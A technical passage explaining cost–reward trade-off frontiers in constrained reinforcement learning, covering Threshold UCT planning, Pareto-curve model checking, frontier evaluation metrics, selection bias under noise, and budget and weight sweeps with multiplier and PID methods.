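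One such pass through the model computes the trade-off for every budget and every starting state. But each backup can combine the edges from all possible next states, so a list may become several times longer with each step back from the end, and pruning does not always shorten it.

### Planning with the budget that remains

An agent can also use the lists to keep to a budget while acting. Suppose the robot above starts with a budget of 0.5 and takes the main road, intending to drive fast only if the street is clear. Its remaining budget should become 1 if it sees a clear street and 0 if it sees a crowded one, which average to 0.5. If it kept a budget of 0.5 in both cases, it would drive fast half the time on clear streets and an eighth of the time on crowded ones. Its expected cost would still be 0.5, but its expected reward would fall from 3.5 to 3.25.

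In other problems, keeping the budget unchanged leads to overspending. Kurečka and colleagues give an example with a budget of 0.5, in which an action leads with equal probability to a state where the agent can choose how much to spend or to one where it always incurs a cost of 1. If the agent still has a budget of 0.5 in the first state, it spends it all there, and its overall expected cost is 0.75. To stay within the original budget, it would have to spend nothing in the first state to make up for the cost in the second.

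Threshold UCT, which Kurečka and colleagues propose, makes this correction at every step. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures from the current state, arranges them in a tree, takes one action and then searches again. Each node stores estimated cost–reward points, which the planner updates with the backup described above. The planner mixes the two points on either side of its remaining budget and samples an action. After observing the result, it sets the new budget to the cost that its plan had allotted to that result. If the remaining budget is larger than any plan seems to need, the planner divides the surplus among the possible results, since its estimates may be too optimistic. If no plan seems to fit the budget, it takes the action with the lowest expected future cost.

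Threshold UCT estimates the frontier locally instead of computing it exactly, so that it can handle larger problems. If some policy fits the budget, then with enough simulations per decision, its expected cost exceeds the budget by no more than any chosen margin. There is no matching theorem for its reward.

Kurečka and colleagues compared it with two earlier planners. CC-POMCP adjusts a single penalty weight while it searches. RAMCP searches for reward alone and then solves a linear programme on the sampled tree. In two families of grid tasks, Avoid and SoftAvoid, a robot collected gold and tried to avoid traps. A trap could end the run in Avoid but only added a fixed cost in SoftAvoid. The small maps had 6 × 6 squares and about 10³ states, and the large ones 25 × 25 squares and about 10¹⁷ states. In a third task, a vehicle drove through a model of Manhattan with about 10²¹ states, earned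 1 for each maintenance job it completed, and incurred a cost of 0.1 if it arrived late. The experiments covered 4,048 combinations of map, budget and other settings, with 300 runs of each. For the longest planning time, the table gives the percentage of combinations in which the average cost stayed within the budget.

| Task | Threshold UCT | CC-POMCP | RAMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid, small maps | 78% | 59% | 69% |
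| SoftAvoid, small maps | 96% | 92% | 70% |
| SoftAvoid, large maps | 81% | 91% | 52% |
| Manhattan | 75% | 94% | 25% |

CC-POMCP stayed within budget more often on the two larger tasks, but largely by doing very little. In Manhattan, it turned down almost every job, and Threshold UCT earned up to ten times as much reward. RAMCP earned rewards similar to Threshold UCT's in most of the settings where both stayed within budget, but it often exceeded the budget.

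Kurečka and colleagues also report a looser test, which a planner passes if its expected cost is, with statistical confidence, at most 0.05 above the budget. Threshold UCT passed this test in every Manhattan setting. But the allowance is generous, since the smallest nonzero budget was 0.15.

### Closing in from above and below

Engineers also compute these curves in probabilistic model checking, which proves properties of systems that involve chance, such as a network protocol that must lose fewer than 5% of its packets. *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) computes the trade-off between two such requirements by solving a series of weighted problems. Each solution gives an attainable point and a straight line that bounds the frontier from above at that weight. Joining the points gives a curve on or below the frontier, and the lines together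 give a curve on or above it.

The algorithm starts by optimising each quantity alone. It then looks at each pair of neighbouring points and finds where their lines cross. If the crossing lies too far from the lower curve, it solves a new problem whose weight matches the slope between the two points. For the delivery robot, the steps could run as follows:

| Problem solved | Route found | No policy with cost c can earn more than |
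|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | A | no limit on reward, but c ≥ 0 |
| Highest reward (λ = 0) | C | 12 |
| λ = 5/3, the slope from A to C | B | 14/3 + 5c/3 |
| λ = 3, the slope from A to B | A or B | 2 + 3c |
| λ = 1, the slope from B to C | B or C | 6 + c |

At a budget of 3, the first two solutions show that R*(3) is between 7 and 12, where 7 is the reward from a mixture of A and C. The third narrows the range to between 9 and about 9.67, and the last shows that the value is exactly 9. The final two solutions give no new routes, but they prove that nothing lies above the edges. In general, computing a frontier with N vertices requires solving about 2N − 1 problems, N to find the vertices and N − 1 to confirm the edges.

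Forejt and colleagues usually stop earlier, once no point on the upper curve is more than a chosen distance from the lower one. They used 0.0001. This distance would be a strict error bound if every weighted problem were solved exactly, but their algorithm uses ordinary value iteration and stops when the values change by less than a millionth between rounds. Without discounting, small changes do not guarantee a small error. Suppose a system has a one in ten million chance per step of reaching a goal worth 1 and otherwise stays where it is. It eventually reaches the goal, so the true value is 1, but the first round changes the estimate from 0 to only 0.0000001, and the algorithm stops. Forejt and colleagues acknowledge that their individual points are approximate and report that stricter stopping rules gave very similar results on their examples.

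They added the method to PRISM, a model-checking program, and compared it with a linear-programming version on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory. In a protocol model with 61,017 states, answering a question about a single point on the curve took 144 seconds with linear programming and 0.87 seconds with the new method. The linear programme ran out of memory on the next version of that model, which had 181,129 states. The largest model in the study, a scheduler that trades completion time against energy use, had 2,457,510 states. Computing its whole curve required solving ten weighted problems, which took about 89 minutes.

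### What limits exactness

The curves in that study were simple, and each one with two objectives needed between 2 and 11 weighted problems. For one set of models, adding a third objective raised the number from 6 or 7 to about 60. Forejt and colleagues note that in the worst case the number of faces grows exponentially with the size of the model, and an exact method must visit them all.

A designer can avoid this growth by accepting a small error. Forejt and colleagues credit Papadimitriou and Yannakakis with an influential analysis, published in 2000, of how to approximate such curves. For one reward and one cost, a simple version solves the linear programme at a series of budgets, each 10% larger than the last. Covering the range from 1 to 1,000 takes 74 budgets, however many vertices the frontier has. For any budget d in that range, the policy computed for the next budget up earns at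 least R*(d) and costs at most 10% more than d. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number of programmes, and each can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the model.

Whether the frontier can be computed exactly depends on whether policies can randomise. Suppose a robot passes 30 crossings and must decide in advance whether to take each one fast or slowly. Going fast at a crossing adds a certain reward and cost, and going slowly adds neither. Finding the fixed plan with the most reward within a cost budget is the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

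The frontier can also be very large. If the reward and cost of going fast are both 1 at the first crossing and double at each later one, all 2³⁰ fixed plans have different totals and none dominates another, so the frontier for fixed plans has more than a billion points. If the robot may randomise, the frontier is a single straight edge with two vertices.

Approximation also helps here if the designer can tolerate slightly exceeding the budget. If each crossing's cost is rounded down to a multiple of d/300, a computer can find the best plan for the rounded costs by filling in a table of about 9,000 entries. Rounding lowers the cost of each of the 30 crossings by less than d/300, so the plan exceeds the budget by less than 10%. It also collects at least as much reward as the best fixed plan that stays within the budget. When outcomes are random, the planner must also divide the budget among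 the possible outcomes, which makes the calculation harder.

Model size usually limits exact computation more than the number of vertices does. The large grid in the Threshold UCT experiments has only 625 squares, but each state must also record which of 50 pieces of gold remain. This multiplies the number of states by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, to give 10¹⁷, tens of billions of times as many as the scheduler had. No computer can store a list, or even a single number, for each of them.

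Exact methods also rely on reward and cost being expected totals or averages. In *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), the decision maker weighs losses more heavily than equal gains and overestimates small probabilities, as people tend to. The functions describing this behaviour can produce irrational numbers, so Brihaye and colleagues approximate the value to any chosen precision rather than compute it exactly. Their algorithm takes polynomial time when there are no decisions to make, but exponential time in the worst case when there are.

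### Why learned frontiers need small models

If an evaluator accurately measures the costs and rewards of the policies on a learned frontier, the measured curve is a lower bound on R*(d), since a known policy attains each point. The evaluator also needs an upper bound to know how far the curve falls below R*(d). The lines in the model-checking method provide one only because each is based on the true maximum of J_R(π) − λ J_C(π), and a training run gives no proof that it has reached this maximum.

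Treating the run's result as the maximum can be badly misleading. Suppose training with λ = 5/3 misses route B and returns A, with a score of 2. The evaluator would conclude that no policy with cost c can earn more than 2 + 5c/3, which is the line from A to C. The upper and lower curves would then coincide, so the frontier would appear exact. At a budget of 2, it would show a best reward of about 5.3, although B earns 8.

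The true maximum is therefore available only when the model is known and small enough to solve, unless the task has special structure, as the sensor problem does. Li and colleagues similarly note that the results of methods that sample different weights are difficult to evaluate against the true frontier. The same limitation applies to the Manhattan task, where one planner earned up to ten times as much as another, but with 10²¹ states nobody knows how much more the best policy could have earned.

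## How can you tell whether an estimated frontier is accurate?

When a task is too large to solve exactly, an evaluator has only a set of trained policies and measurements of their costs and rewards. The curve through those measurements can differ from R*(d) in four ways, each with a different cause.

### Four kinds of error

Training may produce a policy that earns less than the best possible reward for its cost. If it gives the delivery robot a route with cost 6 and reward 10, that route earns 2 less than route C. The curve may also have a gap, a range of costs for which training found no policy, as when it finds routes A and C but misses B. A policy's actual cost may differ from the budget the designer requested. And a policy may look better than it is because the evaluator measured it on lucky episodes.

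The choice of horizontal axis can make one of these errors look like another. Suppose the designer requests a budget of 2 and training returns a mixture of B and C with cost 3 and reward 9. The mixture lies on the true frontier but exceeds its budget. A plot of reward against requested budget places it at (2, 9), above the true best reward of 8, so the violation looks like exceptional performance. If the designer requests a budget of 6 and training returns B, the same plot shows a reward 4 below the best, even though B is on the frontier. Plotting reward against realised cost avoids both mistakes, but the designer then needs a second plot, of realised cost against requested budget, to check whether each policy's cost matches the budget.

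### Hypervolume

Researchers most often score a set of policies by its hypervolume, the area of outcomes that the set dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. Let R̂(c) be the highest reward among the found policies that cost at most c. With a reference cost c_ref and a reference reward r_ref, the hypervolume is

HV = ∫ max(0, R̂(c) − r_ref) dc, from the lowest cost found up to c_ref.

Suppose the robot's reference point has cost 6 and reward 0. With routes A, B and C, R̂ is 2 for costs from 0 to 2 and 8 for costs from 2 to 6, so the area is 2 × 2 + 4 × 8 = 36. Adding D raises R̂ to 9 for costs from 4 to 6, which increases the area to 38. If the robot can mix routes, the curve has straight edges instead of steps, and the area is 2 × 5 + 4 × 10 = 50.

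If the evaluator ignores mixtures, a weight sweep that finds every vertex therefore scores only 72% of the maximum. It also scores lower than a method that finds D as well, even though a robot that can mix routes doesn't need D. The evaluator should use the straight-edged curve if the robot may mix routes and the staircase if it may not. With the staircase, the highest possible score is 38.

The choice of reference point can also reverse the ranking of two sets. Route C adds nothing to the area computed above because its cost equals the reference cost. The set of A and B therefore scores higher than the set of A and C, 36 to 12. If the reference cost is 20 instead, the scores are 148 and 180.

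Hypervolume is Pareto compliant, which means that if one set of policies dominates another, the dominating set always has the larger hypervolume. *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (Branke, 2023) identifies only one other common measure with this property. But hypervolume is hard to interpret, as Reymond and colleagues point out, because a given increase may make little difference to the user and a single extreme point can change the total greatly. In their results on Deep Sea Treasure, a small game in which a submarine trades fuel against the value of the treasure it finds, one method found only the two extreme points of a ten-point frontier, yet its average hypervolume was 98% of that of the method that found all ten.

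### Distance from the true frontier

The ε-indicator measures how far the found set is from the true frontier at the worst place. For a point p on the true frontier F and a set S of found policies, define

e(p) = min over q in S of max(0, J_R(p) − J_R(q), J_C(q) − J_C(p)).

The value e(p) is the smallest loss of reward or increase in cost that a user who wanted p must accept. The ε-indicator is the largest e(p) on the frontier, and the mean ε-indicator is the average e(p). Reymond and colleagues instead use the largest absolute difference on any objective, so a found policy also counts as distant if it is much better than p on one objective.

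If training finds A and C but misses B, then e(B) is 4, because C costs 4 more than B and A earns 6 less. The ε-indicator is 4, and the mean over the three vertices is about 1.33. Because the ε-indicator measures the worst case, it would still be 4 if the frontier had a hundred vertices and training had found all the others, whereas the mean would fall to 0.04. The mean weights each point on the list equally, as if users were equally likely to want any of them, so it depends on how the evaluator chooses those points.

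Both versions also depend on units. If the designer records cost in units one tenth as large, C's extra cost becomes 40, A becomes the closest point to B, and the ε-indicator rises to 6. Reward and cost therefore need a common scale for the indicator to be meaningful. The set A, B and C has an ε-indicator of 0 against the list of vertices, but 2 against the full curve if the robot cannot mix policies, because the frontier point with cost 4 and reward 10 is 2 away from both B and C.

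Coverage ratio counts matches instead of measuring distances. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* treats a found point as a match if its total absolute difference from some point in the convex coverage set is at most a chosen fraction of that point's own size. Precision is the number of matching points divided by the number found, recall is the same number divided by the size of the convex coverage set, and

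coverage ratio = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose training finds A, C and D, and the tolerance is 5%. A and C match members of the convex coverage set, which has three members, so precision, recall and the coverage ratio are all 2/3. D counts as a mistake, although it is the best single route for a budget of 4. The coverage ratio can also be too high when the tolerance is loose, because the formula counts matching points rather than matched vertices. With a tolerance of 28%, D counts as a second match for C and the ratio rises to 1, even though no found route is within that distance of B.

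### Scores by weight and by budget

A user with a particular penalty weight cares about the score J_R − λJ_C that the agent achieves at that weight. Adaptation error is the average relative loss over a range of weights. With h(λ) as the best possible score and u(λ) as the score of the policy the agent actually uses,

adaptation error = average over λ of |h(λ) − u(λ)| / h(λ).

For weights of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, the robot's best scores are 9, 6, 4 and 2. If training misses B, the best available scores are 9, 6, 2 and 2, so the adaptation error is (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 12.5%. This relative error divides each shortfall by the best score, so it becomes unstable when that score is near zero. If route A earned nothing, the best score at weight 4 would be 0 and the error would be undefined.

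Expected utility is the average of u(λ) alone, here 4.75 against a possible 5.25. Evaluators use it when they do not know the best scores. They can use it to rank two methods, but they cannot tell from 4.75 alone how much better a policy could do. Both averages depend on which weights the evaluator includes. If the evaluator used only the weights 0.5, 1 and 4, the missing route B would not lower either score.

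In *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) keep a set of policies and assign each user the one that scores highest at that user's weight. For a policy conditioned on the weight, the evaluator should instead input the weight and score the resulting behaviour. An evaluator who picked the best behaviour afterwards could miss that a network produces route B at the wrong weights.

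Liu and colleagues also report sparsity, a measure of the spacing between neighbouring points, where lower is better. A method can score well by finding a few similar policies and missing the rest of the frontier. In their two-objective simulated ant task, the method with the best sparsity had only about 35% of the leading method's hypervolume.

None of these measures compares a policy with the budget it was given. Yao and colleagues do so with the budget violation,

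violation = max(0, cost − d),

which they average over 13 budgets from 10 to 70, with 50 episodes and five random seeds. They report the average separately for the ten budgets that the agents had not used to gather data. The maximum with zero prevents underspending at one budget from cancelling overspending at another, but an average of 1 over 13 budgets could still come from a single budget that the agent exceeds by 13. An agent that never moves may have no violation at all, so the score is informative only alongside reward.

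The measured violation also depends on whether the evaluator averages before or after taking the maximum. If half the robot's deliveries cost 0 and half cost 4, the policy meets a budget of d = 2, and max(0, average cost − d) is 0. But if the evaluator applies the formula to each delivery, half the deliveries have a violation of 2, and the average violation is 1. The second method never gives a smaller violation than the first, and it penalises variation between episodes that the CMDP permits.

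| Measure | Needs the true frontier? | Errors it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | No | Low reward and gaps, combined in one number |
| ε-indicator | Yes | The worst loss from low reward or a gap |
| Mean ε-indicator | Yes | The average loss from low reward and gaps |
| Coverage ratio | Yes, the convex coverage set | Missing vertices and points off the frontier |
| Adaptation error | Yes, the best score at each weight | Low reward, gaps, and wrong responses to a weight |
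| Expected utility | No | The same, but only in comparisons between methods |
| Mean budget violation | No | Realised cost above the budget |

When the true frontier is unknown, evaluators can use the best points found by any method in its place. *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) compares its results with such a "best known front". This works for ranking methods, but if every method misses route B, the substitute frontier will too, and the score won't reflect the error.

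### Why the best-looking points are too good

Every measure in the table takes estimated costs and rewards as its inputs, and the way evaluators choose points for a frontier makes those estimates too favourable. Suppose ten policies all have a true reward of 8, and the evaluator measures each with independent, normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Each measurement is unbiased, but the evaluator then picks the highest. With φ and Φ as the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, the average of the largest of n errors is

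n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

which is about 1.54 for n = 10. The best-looking policy therefore appears to earn about 9.54 on average. With 100 policies, the overstatement grows to about 2.5 standard deviations. More episodes per policy help, but slowly, since the noise in an average halves only when the number of episodes quadruples.

Noise can even create a false frontier, in which equally good policies appear to offer more reward for more cost. Suppose the ten policies also have the same true cost, and the evaluator measures cost with its own independent noise. Sort them from lowest to highest measured cost. The k-th policy is undominated only if it has the highest measured reward of the first k, which has probability 1/k. On average, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9 policies, will look undominated.

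The same bias affects checks of whether a policy meets its cost budget. If ten policies each have a true cost one standard error above the budget, each has a 16% chance of a measured cost within it. The chance that at least one appears to meet the budget is about 82%.

Studies of optimisation under noise have found this effect in practice. In *KNN-Averaging for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimisation*, Klikovits and Arcaini (2021) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a benchmark with a known frontier and ran a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly keeps and varies the best candidates. The reported points lay well beyond the true frontier and were, on average, more than 0.1 away from their own true values. Those true values were still close to the frontier, so the search had found good solutions, but their reported values were too good. Klikovits and Arcaini suspect that noise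 also halted progress, because lucky values made further improvement look impossible.

The quantum control study, which also used an evolutionary search, found that repeated measurements of a single candidate vary, and that the apparent frontier consists of the measurements that noise happened to favor most. At higher noise levels, measuring the same candidates again did not reproduce the reported frontiers, even though those frontiers had looked reasonable.

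Branke distinguishes three mistakes that noisy measurements can cause. The evaluator can include a dominated solution, exclude an undominated one, or identify the right set but mislead the user about which solution suits them best. He also shows that standard scores can improve as measurements get noisier. In his example, a measure similar to expected utility, where lower is better, fell from 12.7 to 7.1 as the noise range grew from ±0.01 to ±0.2, even though the solutions stayed the same.

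His correction simulates a user's choice. For each possible preference, it picks the solution with the best estimated values and then scores that solution's true values. The corrected score rose from 13.0 to 13.4 over the same range, so more noise now gave a slightly worse result. Branke says most work on noisy problems instead scores the true values of the whole set. This avoids the false improvement but doesn't account for the chance that a user picks the wrong solution.

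### Selecting on some episodes and reporting on others

A simple remedy is to use separate episodes for choosing policies and for reporting their performance. The evaluator might run 50 episodes of each trained policy to decide which belong on the frontier and which to recommend at each budget. The evaluator then fixes those choices, runs new episodes, and reports the new averages. Luck in the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the new averages are unbiased estimates of the chosen policies' performance.

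In *Mind the Gap*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of split on ordinary machine-learning models. They tuned a classifier for precision and recall on 1,000 credit records, chose the undominated settings on one part of the data, and measured them again on another. After 500 settings, the hypervolume was 0.656 on the data used for selection. On the new data, it was 0.638 when they kept only the points that still looked undominated and 0.572 when they kept only the worst points. Increasing the search from 200 to 500 settings raised the hypervolume on the selection data but lowered the worst-point hypervolume on the new data, so the extra search partly fitted the noise.

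The gap between 0.638 and 0.572 matters because some evaluators discard points that are dominated on the new data. This second round of selection brings back some of the bias, since a user who chose from the original list might have picked one of the discarded settings. Feurer and colleagues also warn that a method could exploit the procedure by returning as many models as possible, so that the selection happens on the new data. Reporting every policy on the fixed list avoids both problems.

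*Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021) notes that even the frontier of designs already tested cannot be computed from noisy observations, so its main results use noiseless values. Most reinforcement learning tasks have no noiseless values, and the nearest substitute is a large number of new episodes. Reinforcement learning has an advantage over the paper's setting here, because a simulator can produce as many new episodes as the evaluator has the compute to run.

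Repeating measurements for every candidate during the search can take longer than repeating them only for a final shortlist. In the driving simulator that motivated Klikovits and Arcaini, one run takes one to two minutes, so five extra runs for each of 1,000 candidates would take 80 to 160 hours. Running a final shortlist of 20 candidates 50 times each would take 17 to 33 hours. For use during the search, they propose a faster method that averages each result with those of similar candidates already tested. This method assumes that similar candidates behave alike, which is plausible when the candidates are road shapes but less certain when they are neural network weights.

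A designer who must stay within a budget also needs to allow for error in the estimated cost. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) treats choosing a point on a frontier as a statistical testing problem, in which one risk must stay below a set level while another is minimised. Suppose a chosen policy has an average cost of 1.8 on new episodes, with a standard error of 0.2, and the budget is 2. An approximate 95% upper bound on its true cost is 1.8 + 1.64 × 0.2 = 2.13, so the designer cannot yet conclude that the policy is within budget. With four times as many episodes and the same average, the bound would be 1.96. This calculation is valid for one policy chosen beforehand, and the bound must be stricter if the designer tests ten policies and keeps whichever passes.

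### Reporting choices that move the curve

Two evaluators can measure the same policies without error and still draw different curves, for example because only one of them discounts costs. A cost of 1 on each of 100 steps adds up to 100 without discounting, but only about 63 with γ = 0.99. Discounting can also change which policy looks safer, since a cost of 10 after 100 steps counts as 3.7, less than an immediate cost of 5. Yao and colleagues define their budget in terms of discounted cost but calculate violations from the undiscounted sum over an episode, so the two measures could disagree about whether a policy is within budget.

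Averages recorded during training may not match the final policy's results, because the policy changes during training and may also explore. Reymond and colleagues' network, for example, chooses actions at random during training but always takes its highest-rated action afterwards. With a multiplier method, the training average belongs to a mixture of policies. If the robot alternates equally between B and C under a budget of 4, the average cost is 4 and the average reward is 10, which is exactly on the frontier, but the policy saved at the end may be C, which has a cost of 6.

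Smoothing the curve across neighbouring budgets reduces noise but distorts the shape. Because the true frontier is concave, averaging a point with equally spaced neighbours lowers it or leaves it unchanged, and the drop is largest at sharp corners. For a robot that mixes routes, the best rewards at budgets of 0, 2 and 4 are 2, 8 and 10. Their average is about 6.7, so smoothing would understate the reward at B (a budget of 2) by about 1.3. It would also make the corner there harder to find, and the corner is often the most attractive place to operate.

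Averaging over random seeds can also produce a point that no run reached. If one seed learns B and another learns C, their average is again cost 4 and reward 10. Under a budget of 4, the average cost shows no violation, even though the two runs exceed the budget by 1 on average. Pooling the policies from all seeds instead shows what a designer could obtain by carrying out every run. With the reference point at cost 6 and reward 0, a seed that finds A and B has a hypervolume of 36, and one that finds A and C has 12. The mean is 24, but the pooled set has 36. Reymond and colleagues plot the best set found by each method, which shows what the method can achieve, and tabulate means and standard deviations over five runs, which show what a single run is likely to give.

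## What does retraining at each budget or weight recover?

Training a separate policy for each budget or weight estimates the frontier from below. In the largest recent comparisons, the realised cost often landed near the requested budget, but the reward depended much more on the learning algorithm and its settings.

### Sweeping the budget

To sweep the budget, a designer chooses several values, such as 10, 25 and 50, and trains a policy for each with an algorithm that tries to keep the cost within the budget. Because the initial network and the training episodes vary randomly between runs, the designer repeats each run with several random seeds. The designer then runs the trained policies on new episodes and plots average reward against realised cost. Finally, the designer removes every dominated point and, if the agent may draw a policy at random for each episode, every point that lies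 below a line between two others.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained a standard multiplier method at budgets of 15, 25 and 35 on *CRAX*, a set of eight simulated robot tasks. The realised costs followed the budgets in every task. Cutting the budget from 25 to 15 lost considerably more reward than raising it to 35 gained, as expected from a concave frontier. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, costs drifted away from the same three budgets, but that paper trained one seed on one task. *CRAX* generally used ten seeds and 500 million steps per run.

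They also measured how many seeds a reliable result needs. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean. It narrowed to ±40% with three seeds and ±22% with five, and only slowly after that. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 did because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

A sweep over budgets can produce points that cannot lie on the true frontier. *OmniPiano* (2026) trained two constrained algorithms, CPO and CUP, on a task in which simulated robot hands play the piano and the cost measures the power their motors use. It used budgets of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144, with three seeds each. CPO earned less reward at the two strict budgets than at the two loose ones. CUP did not consistently improve with a looser budget, and its playing was least accurate at 144. Any policy that fits a budget of 43.2 also fits 144, so loosening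 the budget cannot lower the best achievable reward. Accuracy is not the same as reward, so some of the drop could be genuine, but poor training is the likelier cause. Both algorithms also exceeded the strictest budget after 5 million steps, so the sweep produced no policy for a user who needed to stay within 4.32.

Methods that learn from recorded data can also incur more cost under a stricter budget. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared several such methods at three budgets and found this in some of them. Removing dominated points hides these failures, so it helps to keep a record of the discarded runs.

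### How a multiplier finds the budget

The most common constrained algorithms adjust a multiplier λ while the policy is still learning. After each batch of episodes, the policy takes a small step towards a higher J_R − λJ_C, and the multiplier follows the rule that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep applying after training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − d)).

Control engineers call this integral control, because λ is a running total of past violations, and it tends to overshoot.

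A simplified example shows why. Suppose that one more unit of cost always brings 2 more units of reward, so the correct multiplier is 2. The policy's cost changes at a rate of 2 − λ, and λ changes at a rate of 0.25 × (cost − d). The budget d is 10, and the cost has just risen to it while λ is still zero. The cost keeps rising until λ reaches 2, at which point the cost is 14. It then falls, but λ keeps growing while the cost is above 10, so λ is 4 when the cost gets back to 10. The cost falls to 6 before λ returns to 2, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

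In this example the multiplier lags behind the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel observed the same lag when they trained a simulated four-legged robot in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020). Their equations, which build on work by Platt and Barr from 1988, also show that the oscillation dies out if each extra unit of cost brings less reward than the one before, because the push towards a higher cost then weakens as the cost rises. A straight edge of the frontier doesn't provide this damping, since each extra unit of cost brings the same reward.

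Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the multiplier, one for the current violation and one for a rising cost:

λ = max(0, K_P(cost − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, cost − previous cost)).

Here I is the running total of cost − d, which cannot fall below zero, and the three K values are gains that the designer chooses. This is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. The proportional term makes λ rise as soon as the cost overruns and fall as soon as the cost does. In the example above, with K_I = 0.25, K_P = 1 and K_D = 0, the cost peaks at about 11.5 and settles at 10 without dropping below it.

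In experiments, proportional control damped the oscillations at budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200. A faster integral update also removed them, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Adding the derivative term prevented the initial overshoot.

PID control also needs tuning. Gains that are too large cause oscillation, and gains that are too small make the multiplier respond too slowly, according to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a widely used collection of simulated safety tasks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, add that gains that work on one task rarely work on another. They replace the fixed budget with a target that starts at the policy's current cost and moves smoothly down to d, and they estimate and cancel the drift that learning causes. They report average costs up to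 67% lower than with earlier methods. Lower costs help when mistakes during training do real harm, but a frontier sweep needs the final cost to be close to the budget, not far below it.

If the cost is still fluctuating when training ends, the plotted point depends on when the designer stops. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) shows full training curves at budgets of 1.5 and 2.0. In a parking task, the cost spiked above 50 early in training. Later, average costs were often within the budget, but in some tasks they still exceeded it at certain checkpoints.

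### Sweeping the weight

With fixed penalty weights, the designer trains a policy for each weight on a list and then measures its cost. Training has no multiplier that could oscillate and no budget to miss. But the resulting points may cluster together and leave large gaps elsewhere, and even perfect training finds only corners of the frontier.

The useful range of weights also varies by task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) swept eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000 to find how heavily it could penalise cost without losing too much reward. In CarGoal, a driving task, no weight kept the reward high enough to meet the paper's criterion, so it used the smallest, 0.3. A sweep starting at 1 would have missed the highest-reward part of the curve.

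Tomilin and colleagues tested the simplest choice, subtracting cost from reward with a weight of 1. This kept the cost under 25 in 88% of their tasks at the easiest difficulty level, 38% at the middle level and 25% at the hardest. The same weight led to very different costs when the tasks had more hazards or tighter restrictions.

### Starting from an earlier run

Neighbouring weights often have similar best policies, so a designer can start each run from a network trained in an earlier one. In *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mossalam, Assael and colleagues (2016) tried this with deep Q-networks, which estimate the future reward of each action. For each new weight, they copied the network from the closest earlier weight, either completely or with a randomised last layer. They compared both versions with training from scratch, judging each method by its largest shortfall in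 weighted score across all weights.

In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine game with ten treasures, training from scratch had the largest error. Starting from a copied network reduced it, but when that network was already optimal for the new weight, further training increased the error. The increase was smaller if the last layer was reinitialized. In a second task, in which an underpowered car climbs a hill, copying made little difference. Its convex coverage set has only two members, and their policies are too different for one to be a useful starting point for learning the other.

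*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) copies the stored policy with the highest predicted score at the new weight instead of the one with the closest weight. The method tends to pick policies whose scores it overestimates, so it needs long training at each weight to make the predictions accurate. This uses up some of the time that copying saves.

There is less evidence for budget sweeps. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) took agents trained at one budget and ran them at others, such as 10 and 50 for a simulated humanoid. It reports that its algorithm adapted well while others might need more tuning, but this compares algorithms and does not show how much training a warm start saves.

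Tomilin and colleagues made a more direct comparison on four of their hardest tasks. They trained a policy with no constraint for half the available steps, then switched to a constrained algorithm for the other half. This improved on training with the constraint from the start in only one task, where an agent has to step around hazards on a path. In that task, training with the constraint from the start had produced overcautious policies that left much of the budget unused. In a task with a robot arm, all but one of the constrained algorithms exceeded the budget after the switch. A sweep from loose budgets to strict ones could have the same problem, although its steps would be smaller than a jump from no constraint.

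### A sweep of 25 weights on eight tasks

Spoor and colleagues ran a much larger weight sweep on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four of them (Circle, Goal, Button and Push), a small robot moves around a flat area and incurs a cost when it touches or enters something it should avoid. In the other four, simulated bodies called Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant run forward as fast as they can and incur a cost for exceeding a speed limit.

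The weights ran from 0.1 to 10, each about 21% larger than the last. For every weight, Spoor and colleagues trained ten seeds for 35 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that clips updates to keep each policy change small. They averaged reward and cost over the last 5% of training and smoothed the curves. Each run took about 23 core-hours. The whole study, including the 480 runs that compared multipliers, would take 148 days on a 16-core processor.

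In Circle, reward rose steeply up to a cost of about 20 and then levelled off. In Button, reward rose almost linearly with cost. In Hopper, it rose steeply up to a cost of about 25, more slowly from 25 to 300, and then steeply again.

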